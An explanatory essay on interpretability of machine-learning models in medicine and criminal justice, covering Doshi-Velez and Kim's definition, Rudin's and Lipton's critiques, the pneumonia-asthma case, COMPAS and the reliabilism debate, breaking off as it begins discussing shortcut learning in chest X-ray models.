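# Interpretability of black-box models in high-stakes decisions: the Doshi-Velez and Kim framing and its critics

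## Black-box models in hospitals and courts

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present a model in terms a human can understand. Interpretability matters most in places such as hospitals, courts and prisons, where staff act on the outputs of black boxes, which are models whose workings they cannot follow. Some researchers want to keep black boxes and attach explanations to them, while others want to replace them with models that people can understand.

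### From past cases to a risk score

A predictive model takes facts about a case and returns a guess about something not yet known. Developers gather past cases whose outcomes they know, then train the model by running a program that searches for the settings that would have predicted those outcomes best. They test the model on other past cases, which they held back from training. Most of the models in this dispute return a risk score, a number that shows how likely a bad outcome is or how a person ranks against other people.

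*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models using the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. Clinical experts chose 46 facts about each patient that might be relevant to survival. The team trained the models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the remaining 4,352. One model was a neural network, made up of connected units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by different weights, adds the results, and applies a nonlinear function to the total. During training, a program entered a patient's facts, compared the network's output with what had happened (0 for survival, 1 for death), and adjusted the weights slightly to reduce the difference. It went through the training set 20,000 times. For a new patient, the trained network returned an estimated chance of death between 0 and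 1.

These records are structured data, stored in a table with one row per patient and columns that each have a meaning, such as age, respiration rate or sodium level. A chest X-ray, by contrast, reaches a computer as a grid of brightness values, none of which means anything to a doctor on its own. The pneumonia table included X-ray findings only as yes-or-no columns such as "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung), which trained staff had coded from each patient's record. The case for readable models is easiest to make for tables because a doctor can agree or disagree with a rule about pleural effusion, but not with one about a single pixel.

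### Two kinds of black box

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or if it is proprietary and its owner keeps the workings secret.

The pneumonia network was too complicated to understand by inspection, even though it was tiny by present standards, with 63 inputs, eight hidden units and about 600 weights. The team could have read every weight and still not known how the network treated diabetes, because each input feeds into several units and its effect depends on all the other inputs. Cooper and colleagues already counted this as a weakness, writing that it was hard to inspect a trained network to see what it had learned, or to add medical knowledge that the data lacked.

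A proprietary model, by contrast, may be simple enough to calculate by hand. Publishing such a model would let readers understand it, whereas publishing the weights of a large neural network would barely help them understand the network. Some models are both secret and too complicated to understand.

Neither kind matters much when the model picks an advertisement. A decision is high-stakes when it can seriously affect someone's health, liberty or livelihood, as when a hospital sends a patient home or a judge refuses probation. The stakes depend on the decision rather than the model, so a score that is harmless in one setting can be dangerous in another.

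### Pneumonia and asthma

The pneumonia project aimed to predict which patients had a low risk of dying, so that doctors could treat them as outpatients and keep hospital beds for the rest. Hospital care was expensive, and many patients would have been safer and more comfortable at home. The neural networks were the most accurate models the researchers could train, which made them strong candidates for a clinical trial.

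The researchers never ran that trial with the networks. The reason became well known in 2015, when Caruana, Lou and colleagues described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* what a different model had learned. That model was less accurate than the networks, but it produced "if this, then that" rules that people could read. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

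The rule looked absurd because doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that when the team raised it with the project's doctors, the doctors said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals treated them as urgent cases, usually admitting them directly to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

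The rule was true of the data, but it was dangerous because of how the hospital meant to use it. A model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk could have led doctors to send them home, without the care that had made their risk low. Cooper and colleagues had acknowledged that the plan assumed a patient who is very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. This assumption fails for people with asthma. The researchers could not check it because they had data only on hospital patients, and they judged that randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would be unethical.

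Testing on the held-back patients would not have exposed the problem either. The asthmatic patients among them had received the same intensive care and had mostly lived, so a model that called them low-risk would have scored well.

Retellings of the asthma story tend to omit Caruana's point that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should use a model that contains the asthma pattern, because it improves the forecasts. The pattern becomes an error only when someone uses the score to decide who gets that care. Someone inspecting the model therefore cannot judge whether it is fit for use without knowing its purpose.

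The team could have repaired the network for asthma, for example by retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they worried that it had learned similar patterns nobody had noticed. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, and the network had learned that pregnancy was protective. The team instead used logistic regression, a much simpler model based on a weighted sum of facts about the patient. It had made the same mistake about asthma, but as a single negative weight that a person could find and change.

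Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of readable model on one of the old datasets. The asthma pattern turned up again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, and the researchers suspected that these patterns had the same cause as the asthma one. The chest pain pattern had not been visible in the old rule-based model.

The researchers inferred that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern, because a more powerful model trained on the same patients would very likely have learned it. The inference is a good one, but nobody confirmed it by examining the network. No hospital used the network, so it harmed no patients. The later findings do justify the team's worry about unnoticed patterns.

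### COMPAS

The best-known example from the courts is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), first developed in 1998 by the company Northpointe, now equivant. COMPAS predicts recidivism, a return to crime. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) describes the target of the general recidivism scale as a new offence within two years of the assessment, while Northpointe's *FAQ Document* describes it as "any arrest" within two years. These targets differ because police do not catch everyone who offends, and they sometimes arrest people who have committed no offence.

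Other scales cover violent offences and conduct before trial. Northpointe developed the pretrial scale on 2,831 felony defendants from one Michigan county, according to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019).

The information comes from the defendant's criminal file and an interview. For the general scale, the main factors are criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of delinquency. For the violent scale Northpointe went further and printed the form of the equation, which amounts to this:

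*violent risk = − w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocational and educational problems + w₅ × history of noncompliance*

The guide does not give the values of the weights (the *w*s), but it illustrates their effect with an example. A 51-year-old man who was first arrested at 33 scores 3 out of 10 for violent risk. He has several past arrests for assault and other violent offences but no trouble with work, schooling or supervision. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, his score would be 8. The offence that brought him to court does not affect the score, because Northpointe's research found that it did not help to predict violence in general.

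The scores from 1 to 10 are ranks. An 8 means that the defendant's raw score is higher than those of about 70% of a comparison group of offenders, not that the defendant has an 80% chance of committing a new crime. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. If the comparison group were unusually violent, a defendant with a low score could still pose a considerable risk.

The number of inputs to COMPAS is disputed, though anyone could check it if the model were published. Rudin writes that the computation requires more than 130 factors. The company behind COMPAS, equivant, had already rejected a similar figure from other researchers. Its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances* puts the number of inputs to the risk assessment at six and assigns most of the 137 questions to a separate assessment of the person's needs. Yet the company's guide lists 25 items for the general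 scale and 28 for the violent one. Part of the gap probably comes from different ways of counting, since an input such as "history of violence" is itself a scale made up of several questions.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin reviewed a sentence imposed by a judge who had seen the defendant's COMPAS risk scores but not how they were calculated. Wisconsin's corrections department had adopted COMPAS statewide in 2012. Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS bar chart that rated him high for pretrial, general and violent risk. The report also included a warning against using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, but the prosecutor cited them anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing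 the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and later explained that the sentence would have been the same without the scores. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence and set limits on using such scores in sentencing.

Because the COMPAS formula is secret, the news organisation ProPublica had to base its accusation of racial bias on defendants' scores, ages, race and criminal histories. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* is a later attempt to reconstruct part of the formula from public data.

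Such tools are still spreading. In October 2026 Michigan's prison department announced a pilot, due to start in December, in which software from the non-profit Recidiviz will help sort prisoners into security levels, which also affect the programmes they can join. Staff committees used to do this sorting. Dir.bg's *Затворите в САЩ поверяват оценката на затворниците на AI* reports that the department expects predictions of violence to improve by about 30%, and that the basis for this figure is unclear.

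### Three questions and a dispute

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim counted more than 20,000 publications in five years on making models understandable, but they found that researchers did not agree on what "interpretable" meant. Some researchers showed that a system helped people with a task and concluded that it must be interpretable. Others declared a type of model interpretable, such as short lists of rules, and then worked on making that type more accurate. Both approaches relied on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it".

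Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this was reasonable but left too much open. It did not establish whether two models of a supposedly interpretable type were equally interpretable, or whether a doctor with little time needed the same kind of interpretability as a scientist with days to spend. They also read a new European Union regulation as requiring algorithms that significantly affect people to provide explanations by 2018.

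Doshi-Velez and Kim organised the paper around three questions: what interpretability is, why people need it, and how to evaluate it. They answered the first with the definition quoted at the start, but conceded that a formal definition of "explanation" remained elusive. They argued that the need for interpretability comes from incompleteness, a gap between what we want from a system and what we have managed to write into its objective and tests. The pneumonia models are a good example, because their objective was to predict death in hospital, while doctors wanted to know who would be safe at home. For evaluation, they proposed three levels, from experiments with real users on real tasks down to formal measures that involve no people.

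Doshi-Velez and Kim take no side on how to make a model understandable, and the field has split on that question. One approach is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for a model's outputs after training. The other is to use an inherently interpretable model, whose form is constrained so that people can follow its actual computation. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted tests that would judge both by the same standard. Rudin wants hospitals and courts to stop relying on post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions and use inherently interpretable models instead. She argues that an explanation that matched the black box everywhere would make the black box unnecessary, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user cannot tell where. Those who would keep the black box usually believe that complicated models predict better, and a less accurate model can also lead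 to a patient's death or a defendant's loss of liberty.

The pneumonia story is often told in support of readable models, but it also carries a warning about post-hoc explanation. The researchers learned about the network from a second, simpler model, which revealed the asthma pattern but missed the one for chest pain. If they had taken that model for a full account of the network, they might have fixed the asthma pattern and gone ahead with the network. Defenders of post-hoc methods can fairly reply that the rule-based model was never meant to explain the network, and that a method designed to do so might have found more.

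## What it means for a model to be interpretable

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". They took most of this definition from the Merriam-Webster dictionary and added "to a human".

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ..." The "or" makes the definition cover both sides of the later dispute. A short rule that a judge can read presents the model itself in understandable terms, while a separate program can explain a neural network's outputs. But a clear, false account of a model would also satisfy the definition. Doshi-Velez and Kim cannot have wanted that, because they expected people to use explanations to check whether a system's reasoning was sound. The definition therefore also needs to require faithfulness, which is how closely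 an explanation matches what the model computes.

### Understandable to whom

The definition refers to "a human", but people differ in what they can understand and what they care about. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks" and note that these depend on a person's experience. A clinician may think of autism and ADHD together as developmental conditions, while someone else sees two unrelated diagnoses. An expert may prefer a larger model that confirms familiar facts to a smaller, more obscure one. A hospital ethicist may care only about whether the decisions are ethical.

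People also want to understand different things about a model. Someone looking for racial bias needs global interpretability, which means knowing the model's general patterns, such as how it treats age across all defendants. An applicant denied a bank loan needs local interpretability, which means knowing the reasons for that one decision.

Explanation was harder to define. Doshi-Velez and Kim found that philosophers and psychologists had used the word for logical deductions, for descriptions of a mechanism, and for a looser kind of understanding that may stay implicit. For the pneumonia models, "the model lowers the risk for asthma, and this patient has asthma" is a deduction that explains a low score, but not why patients with asthma survived more often. A doctor could easily expect an explanation to cover both how the model works and how the world works, but Rudin points out that in this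 field the word refers only to how the model works.

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted to derive a definition of interpretability from data rather than settle the question by argument. The definition would be operational, meaning that it would define interpretability by how people measure it. Measurements would let them compare, for example, a model that uses only a few facts about a patient with one that matches the patient against a few typical cases.

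Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method. Each cell would record how well people did the task with that method, for example how much a decision tree with fewer than four levels helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30. Researchers would then look for hidden factors that tasks or methods share, using a statistical technique like those that recommend films based on other viewers' ratings. They could use these factors to predict which methods would suit a new task.

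Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that the plan is expensive, because every cell needs an experiment in a real setting. Researchers would also have to work out what the hidden factors mean. Another difficulty is that people may do well with a method because its predictions are accurate, not because they understand it.

### Fairness, privacy, reliability, causality and trust

People often ask for an interpretable model when they really want something else, such as a fair one. Doshi-Velez and Kim define these other qualities separately:

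- A fair model does not discriminate against protected groups.
- A private model protects sensitive information in the data.
- A reliable or robust model keeps performing well when its inputs or settings vary.
- A causal model correctly predicts what would happen if someone changed one of its inputs in the real world.
- A trusted model has the confidence of its users.

A model can be interpretable and have none of these qualities. The asthma rule was readable, but it was not causal, since giving patients asthma would not protect them from pneumonia. Doshi-Velez and Kim see interpretability as a way to check for the other qualities when nobody has a formal test for them. Researchers had already written some formal definitions of fairness and privacy, and they could study those without interpreting the model.

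Trust is the quality people most often confuse with interpretability. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that if trust only means confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability adds nothing. Trust could also depend on which cases the model gets wrong. If it makes mistakes only where people also make them, handing it control isn't expected to make decisions worse. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, add that people may trust an interpretable model less because they can judge it for themselves, as the pneumonia researchers did with the asthma rule.

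### Transparency, constraints, opacity and observers

Lipton divides interpretability into transparency, which is about how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which is about what else people can learn from it. A model can be transparent in three ways. It is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs to the prediction in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when every question in a decision tree is about something like blood pressure. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. People can prove that training a linear model will arrive at a single solution, but there is no such guarantee for modern neural networks.

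Post-hoc explanations can be verbal explanations, pictures of what a network has learned, or similar past cases. Lipton observes that humans are interpretable only through explanations of this kind. A doctor can give reasons for a diagnosis, but nobody can follow how the doctor's brain reached it, and the process that produced the diagnosis may differ from the one that produced the reasons.

Rudin thinks that no single definition can work for every field. In her account, an interpretable model usually has a constrained form, so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the subject. Rudin and colleagues express this as an optimisation problem, which amounts to:

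*choose the model f that minimises: average error of f + C × interpretability penalty of f, among models that satisfy the interpretability constraints*

The penalty could be the number of rules in the model. A constraint could require that the predicted risk never falls as the number of past arrests rises. *C* sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a more interpretable model. If *C* is 0.01 and each rule adds 1 to the penalty, an extra rule is worthwhile only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

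The right constraints depend on the data. A short list of inputs usually makes a model of hospital records easier to follow, but a short list of pixels does not help with photographs. Rudin and colleagues recommend building many models that meet the known constraints and asking experts in the field to choose between them. The experts' reasons help to refine the definition of interpretability. Rudin and colleagues admit that a model that solves the optimisation problem may still not be interpretable enough to use.

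Philosophers have more often asked what people don't know about a model. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2022) distinguishes three forms of transparency, and *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes the corresponding kinds of opacity. Functional opacity means not knowing how a model works as a whole, structural opacity means not knowing how the code implements the model, and run opacity means not knowing how a particular result came about.

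Grote equates the distinction between functional and run opacity with the one between global and local interpretability. The match is close but not exact, because Creel's idea of run opacity also covers the hardware and data used in the actual run. If a clerk mistypes a defendant's number of arrests, a local explanation may correctly show that the arrests raised the score without revealing to the defendant that the number was wrong.

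Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, object that all talk of models being "interpretable by design" presupposes an observer who finds them so. They accept that high-stakes decisions need the kind of constraints Rudin describes. But those constraints suit engineers and experts in the field, and other people may not understand the result. They summarise their view in a formula:

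*explainability = reasoning (transparency | context)*

Even when a model is transparent, a person or a program still has to reason about it in a particular situation with particular background knowledge. That reasoning can go wrong even when the model is simple. Sokol and Vogt cite an experiment in which people shown a drawing of a decision tree tended to pick the input in the top question as the most important, which is not necessarily correct.

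### Five test cases

The differences between these accounts are easiest to see in particular models:

- **A three-rule list.** Rudin gives an example that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.
- **A linear model with hundreds of engineered features.** The model is a weighted sum. Engineered features are inputs that developers calculate from the raw data, such as how much a patient's heart rate varied over six hours.
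- **A very deep decision tree.** This is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions with, say, 20 levels.
- **A simple formula kept secret.** Rudin believes that COMPAS is one, judging by its documentation.
- **A neural network that compares image parts with stored examples.** It might identify a sparrow by comparing its head and throat with those of sparrows in the training pictures.

The authors discuss some of these cases themselves, and the other verdicts below follow from their definitions.

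| Model | Doshi-Velez and Kim | Lipton | Rudin | Creel | Sokol and Vogt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-rule list | Understandable to most people | Simulatable and decomposable | Interpretable | Transparent in all three ways if the code is public | Clear to most observers |
| Linear model, hundreds of engineered features | Depends on the user's expertise | Transparent only in its training | Doubtful: too many inputs, with unclear meanings | Code is easy to inspect, but the whole is hard to grasp | Transparent but hard to understand |
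| Very deep tree | Locally, but not globally | Decomposable; a person can simulate one path but not grasp the whole | Not as a whole, though single predictions may have short explanations | Functionally opaque, but single runs are clear | Transparent, but needs further processing |
| Secret simple formula | Only the owner can present it | Transparent to anyone who has it | Black box | Opaque in all three ways to outsiders | Left aside |
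| Network with stored examples | Depends on tests with users | Not simulatable, but explains by example | Interpretable | Partly opaque | Depends on whether the observer can follow the comparisons |

Only the three-rule list satisfies everyone. The linear model is the most awkward case for the common belief that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. Lipton argues that this belief holds for algorithmic transparency but can fail for the other two kinds. Nobody can keep hundreds of weights in mind, and a weight is hard to interpret when its input is hard to understand. Neural networks usually take raw or lightly processed data, so their inputs at least make sense to people. Linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to perform as well, so a compact network may be more transparent than a very large linear model.

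Even a small linear model is easy to misread. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give an example that predicts a quantity *y* from two inputs, *x₁* and *x₂*, where *x₂* is unrelated to *y* and *x₁ = y − x₂*. The best model is *x₁ + x₂*, which gives *y* exactly. Both inputs have a weight of 1, yet *x₂* on its own carries no information about *y*. The model uses it only to cancel the −*x₂* term in *x₁*.

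Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a good model would use age to adjust the reading. A doctor who saw that the model gave weight to age could wrongly conclude that age was linked to the disease.

Haufe and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably interpret even simple models without knowing how the data came about, though they concede that a model with fewer inputs leaves fewer inputs to investigate. Their objection is strong against anyone who reads a model to learn about the disease, but weaker against someone who only wants to know how the model reached its score, because the weights describe that calculation correctly.

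A deep decision tree can be interpretable locally, for one prediction, without being interpretable globally, as a whole model. A full tree with 20 levels of questions has 2²⁰ end points, or just over a million, but each patient passes through only 20 questions. Lipton therefore suggests two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed for one prediction.

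Rudin makes a similar allowance for large models. A bank's model might contain hundreds of separate grounds for refusing a loan, but a customer who meets one of them needs to see only that one. Sokol and Vogt point out that a program can also compare neighbouring leaves of a decision tree to find what would have changed the decision. A separate program produces this explanation after training, but the explanation is true of the model because it is derived directly from the model's structure. They therefore think the source of an explanation's information matters more than when the explanation is produced.

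The accounts differ over whether interpretability depends only on the model or also on people's access to it, which matters when a formula is secret. Under Doshi-Velez and Kim's wording, a secret formula can be interpretable because its owner is able to present it, even if they choose not to. Rudin calls such a formula a black box, but says that COMPAS would be an interpretable model if it were public. Lipton's three kinds of transparency concern the model's properties, which secrecy does not change. Rudin's classification is more useful to a defendant who wants to check a score, because even a simple formula doesn't help a defendant who can't see it.

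The accounts disagree most about the image network. Rudin counts it as interpretable because it computes its prediction from the comparisons with stored examples. Grote says such mixtures of neural networks and readable parts have "moderate" interpretability, as opposed to the "strong" interpretability of simple models. He doubts that there is a clear line between built-in and post-hoc explanation, and asks whether it matters if a map of the important image regions is part of the network's last layers or added on top of them.

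This network cannot make a prediction without its comparisons, whereas removing a map added on top of a network leaves the predictions unchanged. But the earlier layers, which determine what counts as similar, are as hard to follow as those of any other network. A radiologist could see that the network matched a patch of tissue to a stored tumour without knowing why it found them alike. Rudin and colleagues themselves distinguish fully from partially interpretable models and usually prefer fully interpretable ones for structured data.

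### Whether the word is too vague

In 2016 Lipton noted that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the term. Lipton reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and their claims had a "quasi-scientific" character, and concluded that it was ill-defined.

Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, applies several meanings of "interpretable" to a linear model. The model is interpretable in the sense of being simple, and with a post-hoc method it may also be interpretable in the sense of giving reasons in words. It is not interpretable in the sense of explaining what goes on in the world. For a human decision-maker, the answers are almost the reverse. Because the answer can change with the meaning, calling a model interpretable without specifying a meaning is not a testable claim.

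Definitions have multiplied since then. Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026), in *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*, collect definitions from 13 works. Some repeat Doshi-Velez and Kim almost word for word. Others define interpretability as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision, or as the ability to relate an output to the user's goals and values. One work uses "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, while another uses "interpretability" for understanding a whole model and "explainability" for explaining models that people cannot understand.

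Rudin replies that accuracy has no single definition either. Researchers choose among many performance measures to suit the task, and nobody thinks the study of prediction is unscientific for that reason. This is a good answer to the demand for one definition, but only a partial answer to the charge of vagueness. Each measure of accuracy has a formula, so two teams that apply it to the same predictions and outcomes will get the same number. They can also agree on how many rules a model has, but they still need evidence that fewer rules help the people who will use it.

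The word "interpretable" becomes precise once someone names a purpose and an audience. In medicine, Grote considers opacity a problem only if it gets in the way of a particular goal, such as finding out whether a model will still work in another hospital or helping clinicians decide when to overrule it. Haufe and colleagues show how much the audience matters with three questions that no single explanation answers. A regulator may want to know whether race unduly affects a decision, a physician may want to know whether a model relies on inputs with no biological relevance, and a developer may just want to find inputs that the model does not use.

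The claim "COMPAS is interpretable" is hard to test. It is easier to test a claim that specifies a person, a task and a time limit, such as "a judge can work out in five minutes how the score would change if the defendant were ten years older." Lipton similarly argues that anyone who claims a model is interpretable should fix a definition, and that anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation should state its objective and show that the explanation meets it.

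Few researchers formally define what their explanations are meant to achieve. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to examine 617 papers on explaining machine learning from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% gave such a definition, while 77% proposed a new method.

The 11% is a rough estimate. To check the language model, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions about the papers and agreed with it 88% of the time. There were 20 questions for each paper, so this check is weak evidence of how well the model recognised definitions in particular. A paper could also state its aim clearly in words without giving a formal definition. Even so, the true share would have to be several times higher for formal definitions to be the norm.

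Rudin co-wrote the paper, although she rejects an all-purpose definition. The two positions are compatible because she and her co-authors ask each researcher to specify, in mathematics or in words, what they are explaining and to whom. Moshkovitz and colleagues offer counterfactual explanations as a good example. These identify the smallest change to a person's details that would alter the prediction. That definition is precise enough to test, but it does not guarantee that the explanation will be useful, since a bank could truthfully tell a customer that they would have got the loan if they had been younger.

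## When a model needs to be interpretable

Doshi-Velez and Kim do not ask for every model to be interpretable. Their argument from incompleteness runs roughly as follows:

1. People want some things from a system, such as safety or fairness, that they cannot state completely.
2. Developers cannot train a model to meet a requirement that nobody has stated, and they cannot test whether it does.
3. People who understand how a model reaches its outputs can notice when it violates such a requirement.
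4. A model therefore needs to be interpretable when people cannot fully specify what they want from it.

Some requirements almost certainly cannot be stated in full. Nobody can list every test that a semi-autonomous car would have to pass to be safe, or every hidden factor that could make a credit score discriminatory. Developers can hardly aim for a requirement that hasn't been stated, although a model may meet one by luck.

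The argument depends mostly on the claim that understanding a model lets people notice violations, and only experiments with people can settle whether it does. Doctors noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew. They might have missed a less surprising error.

The conclusion also goes a little further than the premises. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe explanations as only one way to make the effects of a gap visible, and a clinical trial might be another. Their argument therefore establishes a need for interpretability only where nothing else would reveal the problem in time.

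### Incompleteness and uncertainty

Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. When a system combines several sensor readings to locate a missile, its estimate may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain it is and reason with the result. Small datasets and poor sensors create this kind of uncertainty. Incompleteness produces an error of unknown size because nobody has measured what matters.

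Suppose a pneumonia model estimates a patient's risk of death at 5%, give or take two percentage points. The margin describes how precisely the model estimates deaths in hospital. Records from another 10,000 hospital patients would narrow it but not show what happens to a similar patient at home.

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations in which a problem is incomplete:

- **Scientific understanding.** A researcher wants knowledge, and nobody has a complete way of stating what knowledge is. The best the researcher can do is ask for explanations and turn them into knowledge.
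- **Safety.** Engineers can almost never test a complex system from end to end, because there are too many possible inputs and they may not recognise every bad output.
- **Ethics.** A bank may want a fair model for loans but have an idea of fairness too abstract to program. Developers can also miss a bias altogether. Those who built word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, did not intend them to contain gender bias and found it only afterwards.
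- **Mismatched objectives.** A clinical system may choose the treatment that best controls cholesterol without considering whether the patient will keep taking it.
- **Trade-offs.** Two goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction, may conflict, and people may have to decide between them case by case.

Trade-offs between goals fit the argument less well than the other cases. Both goals may be exactly defined, but nobody has decided how much of one to give up for the other. An interpretable model can let people see what trade-off was made, but somebody still has to judge whether it is a good one.

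Doshi-Velez and Kim also suspect that different gaps call for different explanations, and they illustrate the range with driverless cars. One person may be merely curious about how the cars make decisions. Another may have a list of sensor inputs that could send a car 10 centimetres off the road. A third person, between these two, wants to know whether the car drives safely in cities but cannot list the situations that this covers. An engineer with a full list can run the tests, so the argument for explanation is strongest in the middle of the range.

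### Systems that need no explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that a system does not need to be interpretable if its mistakes have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use well enough to trust its decisions, even though it is imperfect. Their examples are ad servers, postal code sorting, and aircraft collision avoidance. Collision avoidance can meet only the second condition, since a mistake could kill everyone on board.

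The statistician Roger Peng doubted that such exemptions from interpretability would last. In *When do we need interpretability?* (2017), he accepts that a viewer cares only whether Netflix recommends a good film, while a scientist who studies air pollution and lung cancer may need a more interpretable model. But he argues that a lack of interpretability is fine only until something goes wrong, because the people in charge then need to know which part to change and may have to find out quickly. If Peng is right, a good record supports using a system now, but it is a poor reason to build one that nobody could repair.

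Doshi-Velez and Kim's exemption for validated systems matters more to hospitals than their exemption for trivial ones, but they do not say how much validation is enough. Their strongest critics would apply the exemption for validated systems to most of medicine.

### The drug analogy

Reliabilism is the view that people may trust a well-validated model without understanding it. Its best-known defender in medicine is Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, he cites decades of research by Paul Meehl and other psychologists, who found that simple algorithms often beat clinicians at specific diagnoses and predictions. Clinicians nevertheless overestimated their skill and neglected the algorithms, which led to more illness and death. This research is good evidence for using algorithms, but not for choosing opaque ones,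 because the algorithms Meehl studied were simple.

London (2019) defended opaque models by comparing them with drugs. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, oppose his conclusion but set out the comparison fairly. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though why it works is still uncertain. The cardiologist Eric Topol adds the example of electroconvulsive therapy, which is highly effective for severe depression although nobody knows why. Doctors accept these treatments because they have evidence of the results.

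London also warns that a convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, a plausible theory that clinical trials eventually disproved. London therefore wants researchers to test models as they test other treatments, preferably in randomised trials that measure patients' health, and hospitals to use each model only for the decision it was tested on. He thinks the asthma case shows the need for that restriction rather than for interpretability.

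London concludes that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice", but he would accept a less accurate model given concrete assurance that its other benefits to patients made up for the errors.

A trial could have exposed the asthma problem only by sending asthmatic patients home, whereas reading the rule exposed it without that risk. So even someone who regards trials as the final test has a reason to want an interpretable model before the trial starts.

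### Four conditions of reliability

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, begin with an objection to explanations. If a doctor uses a second program to explain a model they don't understand, they need a reason to believe the second program. If that program is opaque too, the doctor has the same problem again. This is a good objection to post-hoc explanations, but it has much less force against an inherently interpretable model, which the doctor can read directly without a second program.

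Durán and Jongsma propose to look for reasons for trust outside the model. They adapt four from earlier work on computer simulations:

- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers check whether a result reflects the core of the model or comes from an arbitrary choice in how they built it.
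- **A history of successful and unsuccessful use.** People look at how this system and the methods behind it have performed before.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge and approve the system and its results.

A hospital that uses software to calculate chemotherapy doses could then trust a dose because the software has a reliable process behind it, even if nobody can retrace the calculation. Formally, the account amounts to this:

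*P(next results are trustworthy | a reliable system produced them) > P(next results are trustworthy | an unreliable process got the earlier ones right by luck)*

Grote finds this a weak standard, since a model that slightly improves on a bad predecessor could count as reliable. He also objects that the four conditions have no thresholds, so a hospital cannot tell how many validation sites it needs or how large a drop in accuracy to tolerate. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, answer that they never intended a fixed list. They say that others can add conditions and rank them, and that trust in a system comes in degrees. This makes the account more flexible, but it still doesn't give the hospital a threshold.

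Their position on transparency is also less settled than the title of their first paper suggests. They say reliabilism does not require transparency, then propose transparency as a further sign of reliability, and at one point call it necessary but not sufficient. If they mean that transparency is only a further sign, they and Doshi-Velez and Kim disagree mainly about how much the other evidence can establish without it.

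Durán and Jongsma think a doctor cannot decide what to do from a reliable result alone. If a model correctly identifies a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both are trying to be safe. They would still have to weigh the harms even if the model were more accurate.

### Hidden shortcuts in X-ray models

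A model can pass a validation test by using information unrelated to disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. They scored their neural networks by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

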